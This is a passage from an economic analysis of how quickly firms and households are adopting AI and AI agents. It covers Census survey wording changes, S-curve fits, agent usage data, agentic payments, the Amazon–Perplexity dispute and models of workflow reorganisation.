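| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting each firm by its number of employees therefore gives a much higher figure. The Census Bureau did this with extra questions it added to BTOS between November 2025 and January 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper on the results, reports that 18% of firms used AI and these firms employed 32% of workers. Applying the October rates to the shares of jobs in the table gives about 34%. That is probably too low, because the top size class groups firms with 300 employees with firms that have 300,000. The working paper reports rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

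AI use also rose quickly among large firms, from about 30% of those with at least 250 employees in February to 40.7% in October. The smallest firms started later. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant change between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 employees. But by October, 23.3% of firms with one to four employees used AI, a slightly higher share than among firms with five to nineteen. The owner of a three-person firm can decide alone to try a chatbot on one job.

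*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms using AI had it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions that the Census Bureau asked about. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52% of firms using AI), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Two thirds of firms using AI relied on it only to help people with their tasks, so at most a third, or about 6% of all firms, could have been using it to take over a task completely.

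Firm adoption figures also leave out some use by workers. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms had adopted it in a business function, so employees in some firms had started without a formal decision. Some firms had also adopted AI that their workers didn't use.

Adoption rates vary more by industry than by firm size. In early May the rate was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software companies, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. Health care's rate was 27.6% in early October, above the national average, which is surprising because Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on it as an example of slow adoption. Nursing homes and other residential care providers were about half as likely to use AI as doctors' offices and other outpatient providers. But a clinic that uses AI only to write up its notes counts as a user, so the rate doesn't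 show that clinics trust AI with decisions about patients.

Figures from the Czech Republic are higher. Podnikatel.cz's *Zdvojnásobil se počet českých firem, které používají AI* ("The number of Czech firms using AI has doubled") reports the Czech Statistical Office's results for 2026. Nearly three quarters of large firms used AI, and 31% of all firms used it to generate text, program code or speech. Only 17% paid for cloud tools based on generative AI. The office asks about particular uses, which may remind firms of some they would forget if asked one general question. Czech firms took longer to adopt the cloud. The number paying for it more than tripled over ten years, reaching 60% of firms.

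### Two changes of question

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. The bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". A wholesaler that used a chatbot only to write sales emails could reasonably answer no to the old question but would answer yes to the new one.

EIG, an American think tank, puts the old measure at 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 and 10% in September 2025. Two months later, the first reading with the new question was 17.3%. The old measure had been rising by about four percentage points a year, which would have added less than one point in two months, so the new wording explains nearly all of the jump. The wording mattered most for firms that use AI in office work but not in making their product. Allen found that when the question changed, the rate rose by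 159% in manufacturing but by only 47% in professional services, where office work is what firms sell.

The change came just after the old measure had fallen among large companies, from around 14% in July 2025 to 12% by September. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* took the fall as a sign that adoption had stalled, and cited other surveys in which use at work was flat or falling. The rise of about ten points among large firms during 2026 shows that any stall was short. Nobody can tell whether the dip was real or noise, because the bureau stopped asking the old question.

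The Census Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The question now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first survey with the new term, while "yes" answers fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. The bureau has not explained the rise. If firms answered "do not know" because the new term confused them, the small fall in "yes" answers is misleading, because among firms that answered yes or no, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. In the next survey, 25.0% of all firms answered "yes".

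### Fitting an S-curve to the survey

Two readings and an assumed ceiling K are enough to calculate the speed b of a logistic curve. If the share rises from p1 to p2,

b = [ln(p2 / (K − p2)) − ln(p1 / (K − p1))] / years between the readings

The readings of 17.3% and 24.6% are 0.88 years apart. Both come from the same question, since they were taken before the second change of wording. The table shows the results for three ceilings.

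| Ceiling, share of all firms | Speed b | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Reaches 90% of ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.50 | 8.7 | 2033 |
| 60% | 0.61 | 7.2 | end of 2030 |
| 30% | 1.37 | 3.2 | spring 2027 |

Assuming every American firm eventually adopts AI, it is spreading among them about as fast as hybrid corn spread in Alabama, where b was 0.51, and half as fast as in Iowa. That rate is too fast for adoption to take several decades, but slower than Amodei's description of Anthropic's customers might suggest.

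Two readings alone are weak evidence, because an unusual first or last survey would change the result. But a straight line through all 24 readings, on the formula's logarithmic scale, also gives a b of 0.50. The old question, on which the share rose from 4.6% to 10% in about 20 months, gives the same b. The speed apparently doesn't depend heavily on how the Census Bureau words its question, although the level does.

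The speed has not been steady, though. Between mid-November and early May the share rose by 2.2 points, which implies that going from 10% to 90% would take about 14 years. From then until early October it rose by 5.1 points, which implies about 6 years. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% would have risen by nearly the same amount in both periods. Better models may have sped up adoption during 2026, or growth in the first period may have been unusually slow by chance. The share does fluctuate between readings, and in one two-week period it fell from 18.9% to 17.5%.

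The acceleration is evidence against a ceiling as low as 30%. With that ceiling, the curve would have passed its steepest point, at 15%, before the new question began, so the increases should have been shrinking. The acceleration doesn't show whether the ceiling is 60% or 100%.

Firms seem to know their plans for AI six months ahead, and recently slightly more have used it than expected to. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late April, 23.0% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. By October, about 24.5% were. Allen found that in early 2025 about 9% expected to use AI by the summer, and about that many did.

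None of this measures how quickly firms are adopting agents. A firm that first used a chatbot in 2025 and started using an agent for its accounts in 2026 is counted once, as adopting AI in 2025.

### Why other surveys find far more AI

Several surveys from the same months as BTOS found much higher rates. Allen compares the 18% in BTOS with results from two other surveys in November 2025. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a survey of individuals, 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work. Results from the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, a survey of executives, imply that 78% of the workforce were at firms that used some form of AI and 54% were at firms that used language models.

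Differences in whom each survey samples and whether it counts firms or workers can't explain most of the gap between the Census Bureau's 18% and the 78%, though Allen thinks they are the main reason the surveys differ. When the Bureau weighted its survey by employment, the rate rose from 18% to 32%, which leaves 46 of the 60 points unexplained.

Allen's other suggestions may therefore matter more than he allows. Executives may know about uses that the person filling in a Census form doesn't, and about a tenth of BTOS respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. Senior leaders may also feel pressure to say their firm uses AI. Firms that answered the old BTOS question may still think the new one is about substantial use. Executive surveys can also count very light use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States,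 Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only an hour and a half of use a week.

In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week. The share using it daily had grown by about a third in a year, roughly as fast as the share using it at all.

Payment records don't depend on what people remember or want to admit. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. But the data appear to come from Ramp, a financial technology company whose customers are probably keener on new software than the average firm.

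Yu and colleagues used the annual reports that America's largest listed companies must file with the securities regulator, because the law forbids materially false statements in them. They used a language model to score each company on its paragraphs about AI, from 1, for no mention of using it, to 5, for AI at the core of the business. In 2025, 11% of the S&P 500 scored 5. Another 10% scored 4, which means the company used AI in production and expected a financial result from it. In 2022, 5% scored 4 or 5.

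About two thirds of the companies that scored 5 were technology companies, and only around 4% of other companies scored 5. Even this measure doesn't count agents. Meta scores 5 partly because it uses AI throughout its products, which is weak evidence of how much of its office work it has handed over.

### Agents among OpenAI's customers

Johnston and colleagues have the most detailed figures on agents, drawn from OpenAI's Codex records. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, doubling about every nine weeks. For a technology near the bottom of its S-curve, that rate means a b of nearly 4 a year, about eight times the figure for AI in BTOS.

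Part of this growth came from changes to the product. OpenAI opened Codex to people on free plans and released desktop apps for Mac and Windows, then released an update aimed at office work. Some new users may also have switched from a rival's agent.

Users also gave Codex larger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of people with personal accounts sent it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. A language model estimated these times from the text of the requests, so the trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves. The figures don't measure whether Codex finished the tasks.

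In June, Codex produced nearly all the output tokens for OpenAI's staff, a much smaller share for its business customers, and a still smaller share for people on personal plans. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's ability mattered, people with the same model would use it in similar ways. They attribute the differences to workers' skills, managers' expectations, access to files and systems, and procedures for reviewing the agent's work.

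The three groups also do different jobs, and OpenAI's staff pay nothing for extra use. Comparing people in the same profession removes the difference in jobs. Codex produced 17.6% of all output tokens for business customers' legal staff, compared with more than 90% for the average user in almost every department at OpenAI.

In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex, although its engineers already did more than half of their AI work with it. Codex's share of AI work in those two departments reached about 20% in early April and about 75% within another month. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% would take less than two months, whereas the railroads Mansfield studied needed nine years on average to replace their steam locomotives. OpenAI ran training sessions and regularly collected staff feedback during the same months, which supports Amodei's view that organisations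 cause much of the delay. But the models and the Codex app also improved over that period, and nobody has separated the effects.

Outside OpenAI, a few heavy users account for most agent use. Suppose nine engineers each generate 1,000 tokens with a chatbot and a tenth generates 91,000 with an agent. The agent produces 91% of all the tokens, but the agent share of each engineer's tokens averages only 10%. That average is a better guide than the total to how far agents have spread through a profession. Among engineers at OpenAI's business customers, Codex actually produced 88.3% of all tokens, but an average of only 26.8% of each engineer's tokens. For legal staff, the average was 1.9%.

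OpenAI's staff also tend to run more agents at once than business users do. In one week of June, 28.6% of them had five or more agents working at the same time at some point, while about two thirds of business users never ran more than one. Even so, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for only two and a half hours on 11 June.

Johnston and colleagues report that business customers' use in June 2026 looked much like OpenAI's own in the second half of 2025. That puts these customers six months to a year behind the company that makes the product. They may take longer than a year to catch up, because they have to solve problems that OpenAI doesn't have, such as how to give an outside company's agent access to confidential files.

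OpenAI's records cover only its own products, so they could also understate agent use. If a firm's programmers use Anthropic's Claude Code and its other staff use ChatGPT, OpenAI's data would show almost no agent use at that firm.

### What makes customers use more

Chatterji and colleagues followed companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. Total output tokens grew sevenfold across these companies between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among those that had bought it by June 2025. Most of these tokens came from ordinary chatbot use, so the fourfold growth shows how quickly firms increase their use of AI after adopting it, but not how quickly they replace chatbots with agents.

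The timing of the growth favours Patel's view, in his dispute with Amodei, that the models' ability was holding back use. Growth sped up in early 2026 at companies that had started using the product at different times. If it had come mainly from companies learning to use AI and extending it to more staff, it should have depended on how long ago each company had bought the product. Something that affected all the companies at once must have caused the speed-up, and better models or features are the obvious candidates. Longer answers could also have contributed, because they produce more tokens without any more work getting done.

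Larger companies are more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise. Among American listed companies, the median buyer had 2,934 employees and the median non-buyer 424. But larger buyers had fewer weekly users and generated fewer tokens per employee than smaller ones. Mansfield found the same pattern when railroads adopted diesel locomotives. The 40.7% rate among large firms in BTOS therefore probably overstates how much of their work AI does.

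Buyers had also spent more per employee on administration, sales and research in earlier years. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that this spending left them with staff and procedures that made AI easier to introduce. This is relevant to whether firms must reorganise before they can profit from agents.

### Coding agents on GitHub

Programmers leave a public record of agent use that doesn't depend on any one seller. A coding agent may list itself as co-author of a change to the code, and its users often save a file of instructions for it alongside the program. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for these traces and estimated that 22.2% had used a coding agent by 21 February 2026, or up to 28.7% with a looser count.

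Most of this happened within a year, because the rapid growth began in March 2025. If about 1% of projects used agents then, b was roughly 3.5 a year, close to the figure for Codex. New projects were more likely to use agents, but large, mature projects had otherwise adopted them about as often as small ones. Some established organisations also used them.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Programmers can switch off the co-author line, which hides the agent, while an instruction file may show only that someone once tried an agent. A project with a single trace of an agent counts as much as one that agents mostly wrote. Still, GitHub provides the clearest evidence that agents can spread in one or two years instead of eight or nine, at least among people who can install the tool themselves and check its work by running the code.

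### How many firms use agents

Estimates of agent use outside programming differ enormously, and one survey shows why. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners, all graduates of its own training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) adds that 18% used "agentic AI", apparently as a share of those who used any AI, which would be about 15% of all the owners.

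But 54% used AI features inside software they already had, and the examples include agents in QuickBooks, a bookkeeping program. If all those features counted as agents, about 46% of all the owners would be using agents. An owner might not think of the QuickBooks feature that categorizes expenses as an agent, even though the company that sells it calls it one.

A stricter definition gives a far lower number. The US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling company Ipsos asked workers at small businesses how they used AI. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that half of them used it, but only 6% of those users, or 3% of all the workers, automated workflows with minimal human involvement. This figure counts individual workers, whereas a survey of owners would count a whole firm as a user if one employee had an agent.

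Estimates of adoption depend as much on which firms are surveyed as on the definition. The business owners Goldman Sachs surveyed had applied to a business training programme, and 86% of them used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees in BTOS. If 18% of the AI users in BTOS also used agents, about 4% of small American firms would be using them. The true figure could be lower, since graduates of the programme are probably more adventurous than other owners who use AI. It could also be higher if many firms have agents in their existing software without knowing it.

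No comparable figure exists for large firms, because the main BTOS question doesn't separate agents from other AI. Its 2025 wording listed "virtual agents" as an example, but that term usually means automated customer-service assistants, many of which only answer questions. The Census Bureau could fill the gap by asking firms whether they had let AI complete a multi-step task in their own software during the previous two weeks.

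## How quickly households and individuals are taking up agents

Individuals could take up agents faster than firms do because they don't need approval from managers or a legal department. They have been quick to try chatbots. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that 44.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in the third quarter of 2024 and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Their survey asks only whether people use it, at work or elsewhere, so the figures don't distinguish constant use from an occasional question.

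The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, whose adoption monitor compares several surveys, also gives 62% for May 2026. Nearly 90% of users say they use AI every week, but only a quarter, or about 15% of adults, use it every day. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* put daily use at 10.6% in August 2024. Daily users were about a quarter of all users in both years, so daily use has grown because more people use AI.

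With a ceiling of 100%, the quarterly figures imply a speed b of 0.40, slightly below the 0.50 for American firms. But the same curve would put generative AI use at 29% of adults in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, which is far too high. Adoption must have been much faster in the first two years than since, probably because anyone curious could try a chatbot at once, while the people who held back saw less use for one.

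### The comparison with the PC and the internet

An early round of the same survey found that generative AI spread faster than the PC. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reports that AI also outpaced the internet, with 39% of American adults using it within two years of ChatGPT's release, compared with 20% for the internet at the same age. The comparison depends on the start dates, which the St. Louis Fed sets at each technology's first mass-market version. It takes these to be the IBM PC (August 1981), the internet's opening to commercial traffic (April 1995) and ChatGPT.

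The size of AI's lead over the internet depends on the start dates chosen. Some customers could buy internet access in 1989, and OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020. From those dates, AI took about four years to reach the level of adoption that the internet reached in about eleven. If the internet's start date is moved to 1995, its time falls to about five years, and most of AI's lead disappears.

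The larger problem is cost. Narayanan and Kapoor raised it about the PC, but it also affects the comparison with the internet, because a family that wanted to go online in 1995 often had to buy a computer first. The comparison mostly shows how fast people will try a free service on a device they already own. Agents can be offered this way too. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, fill in forms and shop, on 8 September 2026, and a week later it was the top free app in Apple's American store, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. But people who download an agent may not give it any tasks.

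### What people ask a browser agent to do

Very few ChatGPT users on personal plans also use Codex, but Codex began as a tool for programmers, so a browser agent is a better guide to household use. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied the agent in Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. They had records of millions of users from July to October 2025, and used software to classify every agent request from a random sample of 100,000 agent users. They counted only requests in which the agent controlled the browser or acted in another application, not ordinary web searches. Five of the six authors work for Perplexity.

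Productivity tasks, such as editing documents and managing email, made up 36% of requests. Learning and research accounted for 21%, shopping for 10% and travel for 7%. The most common single task was help with course exercises. People's first requests were more often about travel or entertainment, and later ones shifted towards paperwork, study and job hunting.

Most shopping and travel requests stopped short of a purchase.

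| What the request was about | Share of all agent requests | Of these, asked the agent to search | Of these, asked it to buy or book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goods | 8.9% | 72% | under 5% |
| Services | 1.0% | 55% | 20% |
| Flights and other transport | 2.7% | 93% | 9.5% |
| Lodging | 1.8% | 93% | 5.5% |
| Restaurants | 0.4% | 74% | 25% |

Together, these figures mean that people asked the agent to buy or book something in only about 1% of requests. Restaurants have the highest rate, perhaps because most reservations cost nothing to cancel. The data record what people asked for, not whether the agent succeeded.

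People may use agents this cautiously partly because they don't know what to ask for. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that many people trying an agent for the first time were unsure what it could do, how much detail it needed and what they should do while it worked. This should improve with practice. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick et al., Equitable Growth, 2026) reports that workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do.

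### Who uses them

The earliest users of Perplexity's Comet were twice as likely to try its agent as those who joined in October, when it opened to everyone, and made nine times as many agent requests per person. Apart from some people on a waiting list, the early users were subscribers who paid Perplexity $200 a month. Anyone who forecasts household use from this group is therefore extrapolating from people who were unusually enthusiastic and probably had unusually high incomes.

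Richer countries tend to have more agent users per person. Across 100 countries, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between GDP per head and agent users per million people, both on logarithmic scales. Appel and colleagues found a similar pattern for Claude, though most of that use was ordinary chat. Singapore's working-age population used Claude about 4.6 times as much as its size would predict, and Nigeria's 0.2 times, a gap of more than twentyfold per person. Yet people in countries with little use were more likely to delegate a complete task to Claude, even after the researchers adjusted for the kinds of task. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cautions that nearly all such evidence comes from American platforms, so it may miss a lot of use in China.

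Europe also lags behind the United States in AI use. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the difference in use at work to differences in the mix of workers and firms, and finds that adoption is closely linked to whether employers encourage it. The gap at work may also affect household use, because Americans whose jobs suit AI are more likely to use it outside work.

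Older people use AI much less. In a Pew survey from early 2025, 58% of American adults under 30 had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. The 62% figure leaves out everyone over 64, so the share of all adults is probably lower. But among workers who do similar tasks, age, education and sex explain little of the difference in how many tasks they use AI for.

### When it pays to hand over a purchase

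Suppose someone values their time at $20 an hour and an agent gets one purchase in twenty wrong. An agent that does a half-hour grocery order saves $10 of time. If a mistake costs $20 in unwanted food, the average loss is $1 an order. Booking a flight takes an hour and a half, so the agent saves $30 of time. But a ticket for the wrong day might cost $600, in which case the average loss is $30 a booking and cancels the saving.

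Now suppose that checking a purchase takes six minutes, worth $2, and catches nine in ten mistakes. Checking groceries costs more than it saves, but checking the flight raises the gain from zero to $25. This person should let the agent buy groceries unsupervised but approve every flight. A more reliable agent or a shop that accepts returns easily would raise the price at which checking becomes worthwhile.

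Most consumers say they aren't ready to let an agent complete a purchase without their review. In a survey by Okta, which sells login software, 31% said they would be likely to do so, and 41% said they wouldn't do it at all. Among early adopters, 62% would, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026).

Who pays for an agent's mistakes also matters. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But it is harder to call a purchase unauthorised if the cardholder allowed the agent to shop and it bought the wrong thing. The buyer may then have to rely on the shop's returns policy or the goodwill of the agent's maker.

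### Paying through an agent

Companies have designed their first payment systems around these worries. Media News' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy w USA* (2026) ("OpenAI and Google let AI agents pay for purchases in the USA") describes three such systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet to a limited group of American subscribers on 13 November 2026. The user approves each purchase, and neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number. OpenAI says buyers keep their right to dispute a charge. Google began offering checkout inside its Gemini app and AI search in Canada on 4 November. Walmart has announced separate profiles for customers' agents. These agents need approval for every purchase unless the customer sets a spending limit, such as $50, $100 or $200.

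The companies have not settled on one technical standard for how agents, shops and card networks communicate. Google's checkout uses its open Universal Commerce Protocol. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reports that Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others are developing another open standard. A Mastercard system records what the buyer asked for, which could help settle disputes over mistakes. In November, Visa's new programme for shops and payment companies had more than 140 participants, but they were still testing. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single standard will win, although AI companies were reportedly working on common protocols by late November.

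A shopper doesn't need to know any of these names, but a small shop may have to support several systems or miss purchases from some customers' agents. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026) reports that Mastercard's chief executive called the current arrangements a patchwork and said that agents' purchases were not yet significant but were rising every week.

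The research firm eMarketer forecasts that agents will complete $1.44 billion of American online retail sales in 2026, roughly a tenth of one percent of the total. It expects growth of only about 11% a year through 2028. On an S-curve, sales growing at that rate would take more than 40 years to go from 10% to 90% of their ceiling, which is hard to reconcile with sales that rise every week. Agents already influence many more purchases than they make. Adobe found that in September 2026, visitors who reached American shopping sites from AI tools were 90% more likely to buy than other visitors, up from slightly less likely a year earlier, according to Digiday.

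### Shops that refuse agents

An agent saves less time if the largest retailer blocks it. In Perplexity's data, Amazon's site accounted for 3.5% of all agent requests, and no other retailer's reached 1%. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to the American law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity had declined to label its agent's visits in a way that would let Amazon recognise and block them.

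A district court ordered Perplexity's agent, Comet, off Amazon's site in March 2026, and an appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the reasoning. Amazon had relied on anti-hacking laws, which apply to whoever "accesses" a computer. Comet takes screenshots on the user's own machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Because those servers never contacted Amazon's directly, the court held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the site.

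Shops can still sue for breach of their terms of service after the ruling, and a court might rule differently on an agent whose maker's servers contact the shop directly. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that by 1 December a judge had dismissed part of Amazon's amended suit but allowed its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

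The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to admit agents. In September Amazon blocked Meta's Muse, complaining that it doesn't identify itself and may retain customers' information. Meta replied that Muse can use passwords without seeing them, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. Amazon may also have a commercial motive. Country News reports Perplexity's claim that Amazon objects to agents because they don't look at its advertisements. Amazon also has its own shopping agent, Buy for Me, which can order from other companies' sites. Amazon says that this agent identifies itself and that brands can opt out.

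### Value that GDP leaves out

Most of what a household gains from an agent is not counted in GDP, which values services at what buyers pay for them and leaves out most unpaid work at home. If an agent saves a parent an hour of filling in school forms, GDP rises only by the cost of the subscription, which may be nothing. GDP can even fall. If someone uses a free agent to prepare a tax return instead of paying an accountant $200, measured output drops by $200 until the accountant finds other work.

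Economists call the missing value consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it for generative AI in a 2025 newspaper article, *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*. They asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to go without these tools for a month. The average was $98, which for 82 million users comes to about $97 billion a year, or a third of one percent of GDP.

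People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the figure may be too high. It also covers 2024, when nearly all use was chat. Yang and colleagues leave the question of how much users value agents for later work.

If agents saved 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, two hours a week each, the time would be worth about $270 billion a year at $20 an hour, or nearly 1% of GDP. This gain would not show up in labour productivity. Even if people spent the saved hours on extra paid work, total output would rise but output per hour would not.

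## Whether firms must reorganise before agents pay

The slow and fast views of diffusion differ mainly over whether firms must reorganise before they benefit much from agents, as factories did with electric motors, and over how much agents can help them reorganise. A household can hand an agent its grocery order without changing anything else at home, but in a firm the agent's work usually goes on to someone else, and the firm gains little if that person can't keep up.

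### A faster step in front of a queue

Suppose an insurer handles each claim in six steps. Clerks register the claim, check the policy, collect the documents and estimate the loss. A manager then approves the payment, and a clerk sends it. The manager needs 48 minutes per claim, so she can approve ten in an eight-hour day. Nine claims a day reach her on average, but unevenly, so they pile up on busy days. A standard formula for such queues gives the average time a claim spends with her:

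days at approval = 1 / (claims she can approve a day − claims that reach her a day)

With nine claims a day, each spends a full working day there, nearly all of it waiting.

The insurer now buys an agent that estimates the loss in a minute instead of an hour. Customers get their money about an hour sooner at best, and the insurer pays no more claims a day than before. The agent frees an hour of a clerk's time on each claim, but the insurer still has to find a use for it. The wait may even get longer if the clerks use it to clear a backlog. In that case, 9.8 claims a day might reach the manager, and at that pace each would eventually spend five days with her.

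| Situation | Claims reaching the manager each day | Claims she can approve each day | Average working time at approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the agent | 9 | 10 | 8 hours |
| Faster estimates, clerks clear a backlog | 9.8 | 10 | 40 hours |
| Agent also writes a summary that halves her work | 9 | 20 | 44 minutes |
| Half of the claims skip approval | 4.5 | 10 | 1.5 hours |

The last two rows need some reorganisation, because they change what the manager reads or which claims she has to see. (The gain in the last row would be smaller if the claims that skip approval were the quick ones.)

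Programmers have run into the same kind of queue. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a case study of one company that told its staff to use AI to raise output, concludes that human attention and judgment became the new bottleneck.

### Agents that take over neighbouring steps

An agent can do several steps in a row, so people may not have to check each one. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a question, fetches the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps as a chain, the data scientist has to check only the report.

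A simplified version of their model shows how much this can save. Suppose each check takes 12 minutes, and the agent redoes the whole chain whenever the check finds a mistake. The worker's expected time is then

minutes of checking = 12 / (chance that every step in the chain succeeds)

If the agent gets each of three steps right 90% of the time, checking each step separately takes 40 minutes in total, while checking only the final result takes 16. At a success rate of 50%, checking only the final result is slower, at 96 minutes compared with 72. It becomes faster once the success rate passes about 58%, and from then on each further improvement in the agent saves more time than it would with separate checks. Demirer and colleagues use thresholds like this to explain why better AI may do little for a firm at first and then suddenly change how it should organise the work.

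Firms can even save staff time by giving the agent a step that a person does better. Suppose the insurer's agent checks policies and estimates losses correctly 95% of the time, but collects the right documents only 70% of the time. A clerk could collect them in 15 minutes, less than the 17 needed to check the agent's attempts. But if the clerk does this middle step, the agent's work before and after it needs separate checks, and the three steps take 40 minutes of the clerk's time, compared with 19 if the agent does all three.

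A firm can make these savings without changing anyone's job or pay, which supports the fast view. But the savings depend on how the work is arranged. If a clerk has to phone the customer after each of the agent's steps, a single 16-minute check becomes three checks that take 40 minutes. Demirer and colleagues assume the order of the steps is fixed. If a firm could move all the phone calls to the end, it would save the extra 24 minutes, but it would have to reorganise the work to do so.

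A test of the model compared records of the tasks people used Claude for with the order of those tasks in business processes and occupations. AI did consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance. People were also more likely to use it for a given kind of step if they used it for the neighbouring ones. AI did a smaller share of the work where the steps suited to it were scattered, even when just as many steps were suitable. These are correlations, and the records contain no information about costs or profits. A language model worked out the order of tasks for the occupations, but the results were similar for processes that practitioners had documented.

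### What happened when startups learned to reorganise

The most direct evidence on reorganising comes from *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), a field experiment with 515 startups. Every startup received technical training and credits for using AI models. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*).

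The startups with the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the other group, completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They wanted about as many workers as the other group but 39.5% less outside capital. One startup that serves customers on site rebuilt its dispatching, scheduling, bookkeeping and debt collection as a sequence of AI modules.

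Both groups could use the same models, so the gap must come from what the firms knew about using them. This supports Amodei's claim that today's AI could do much more than firms let it do. But the revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups, so a typical startup probably gained much less. Many also started with very little revenue, including one that went from none to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

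The experiment only partly supports the slow view. Reorganising mattered, but case studies and a few weeks were enough to get these firms started. A startup has few old procedures and few staff whose jobs would change, so an established insurer could take far longer to apply the same lesson.

Older firms have had more trouble. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied AI in American factories with data from 2017 and 2021, before today's agents existed. Factories that used more AI were less productive at first. A typical difference in AI use (one standard deviation) was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. Early users that survived later grew faster on average. Much of the loss was in older factories, and dropping management practices that had worked well could explain about half of their loss. Reorganising around a new technology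 can therefore hurt a firm if it abandons practices that work.

Yu and colleagues find a similar dip in profit margins among S&P 500 companies, followed by higher margins at those that use AI most deeply. They find no link between AI use and revenue per employee, and they don't claim that AI caused the differences in margins.

### Why most firms add agents to the old process

In August 2026 the consulting firm Deloitte published a survey of 501 leaders at American organisations that were at least testing agents. Only 15% had agents working together at scale across the organisation. Another 43% were expanding their use, and 42% were still testing or had a few agents in place. The main obstacles were the lack of unified, accessible data (72%), difficulty trusting and governing agents (70%), and the cost and complexity of connecting them to existing systems (67%).

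Many of these organisations put agents on top of the existing process, which Deloitte calls "layering". A software architect at a healthcare company said redesign was too expensive because managers expected a return within three to six months. Redesigning a process can take years, so the short payback period favours adding an agent to the insurer's estimate step, even if changing the approval would bring a larger gain.

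Even among surveyed organisations with agents at scale, only 46% said their processes were ready for agents. More than half had therefore deployed agents widely without preparing their processes first, so reorganisation isn't a condition for wide use. The survey doesn't show whether these organisations earned a good return.

Data problems can also determine which projects a firm starts with. *Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* (2026) describes six weeks at an energy company during which researchers and staff identified 41 possible uses of AI. The company could start with those whose data was ready, even if staff had asked for others more often.

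In 2026, 31% of the leaders in Deloitte's survey expected their organisations to have redesigned at least half of their processes around agents within two years, and 74% within four. If these expectations came true, the share of organisations that had done this would rise from 10% to 90% in under five years, about as fast as hybrid corn spread in Iowa.

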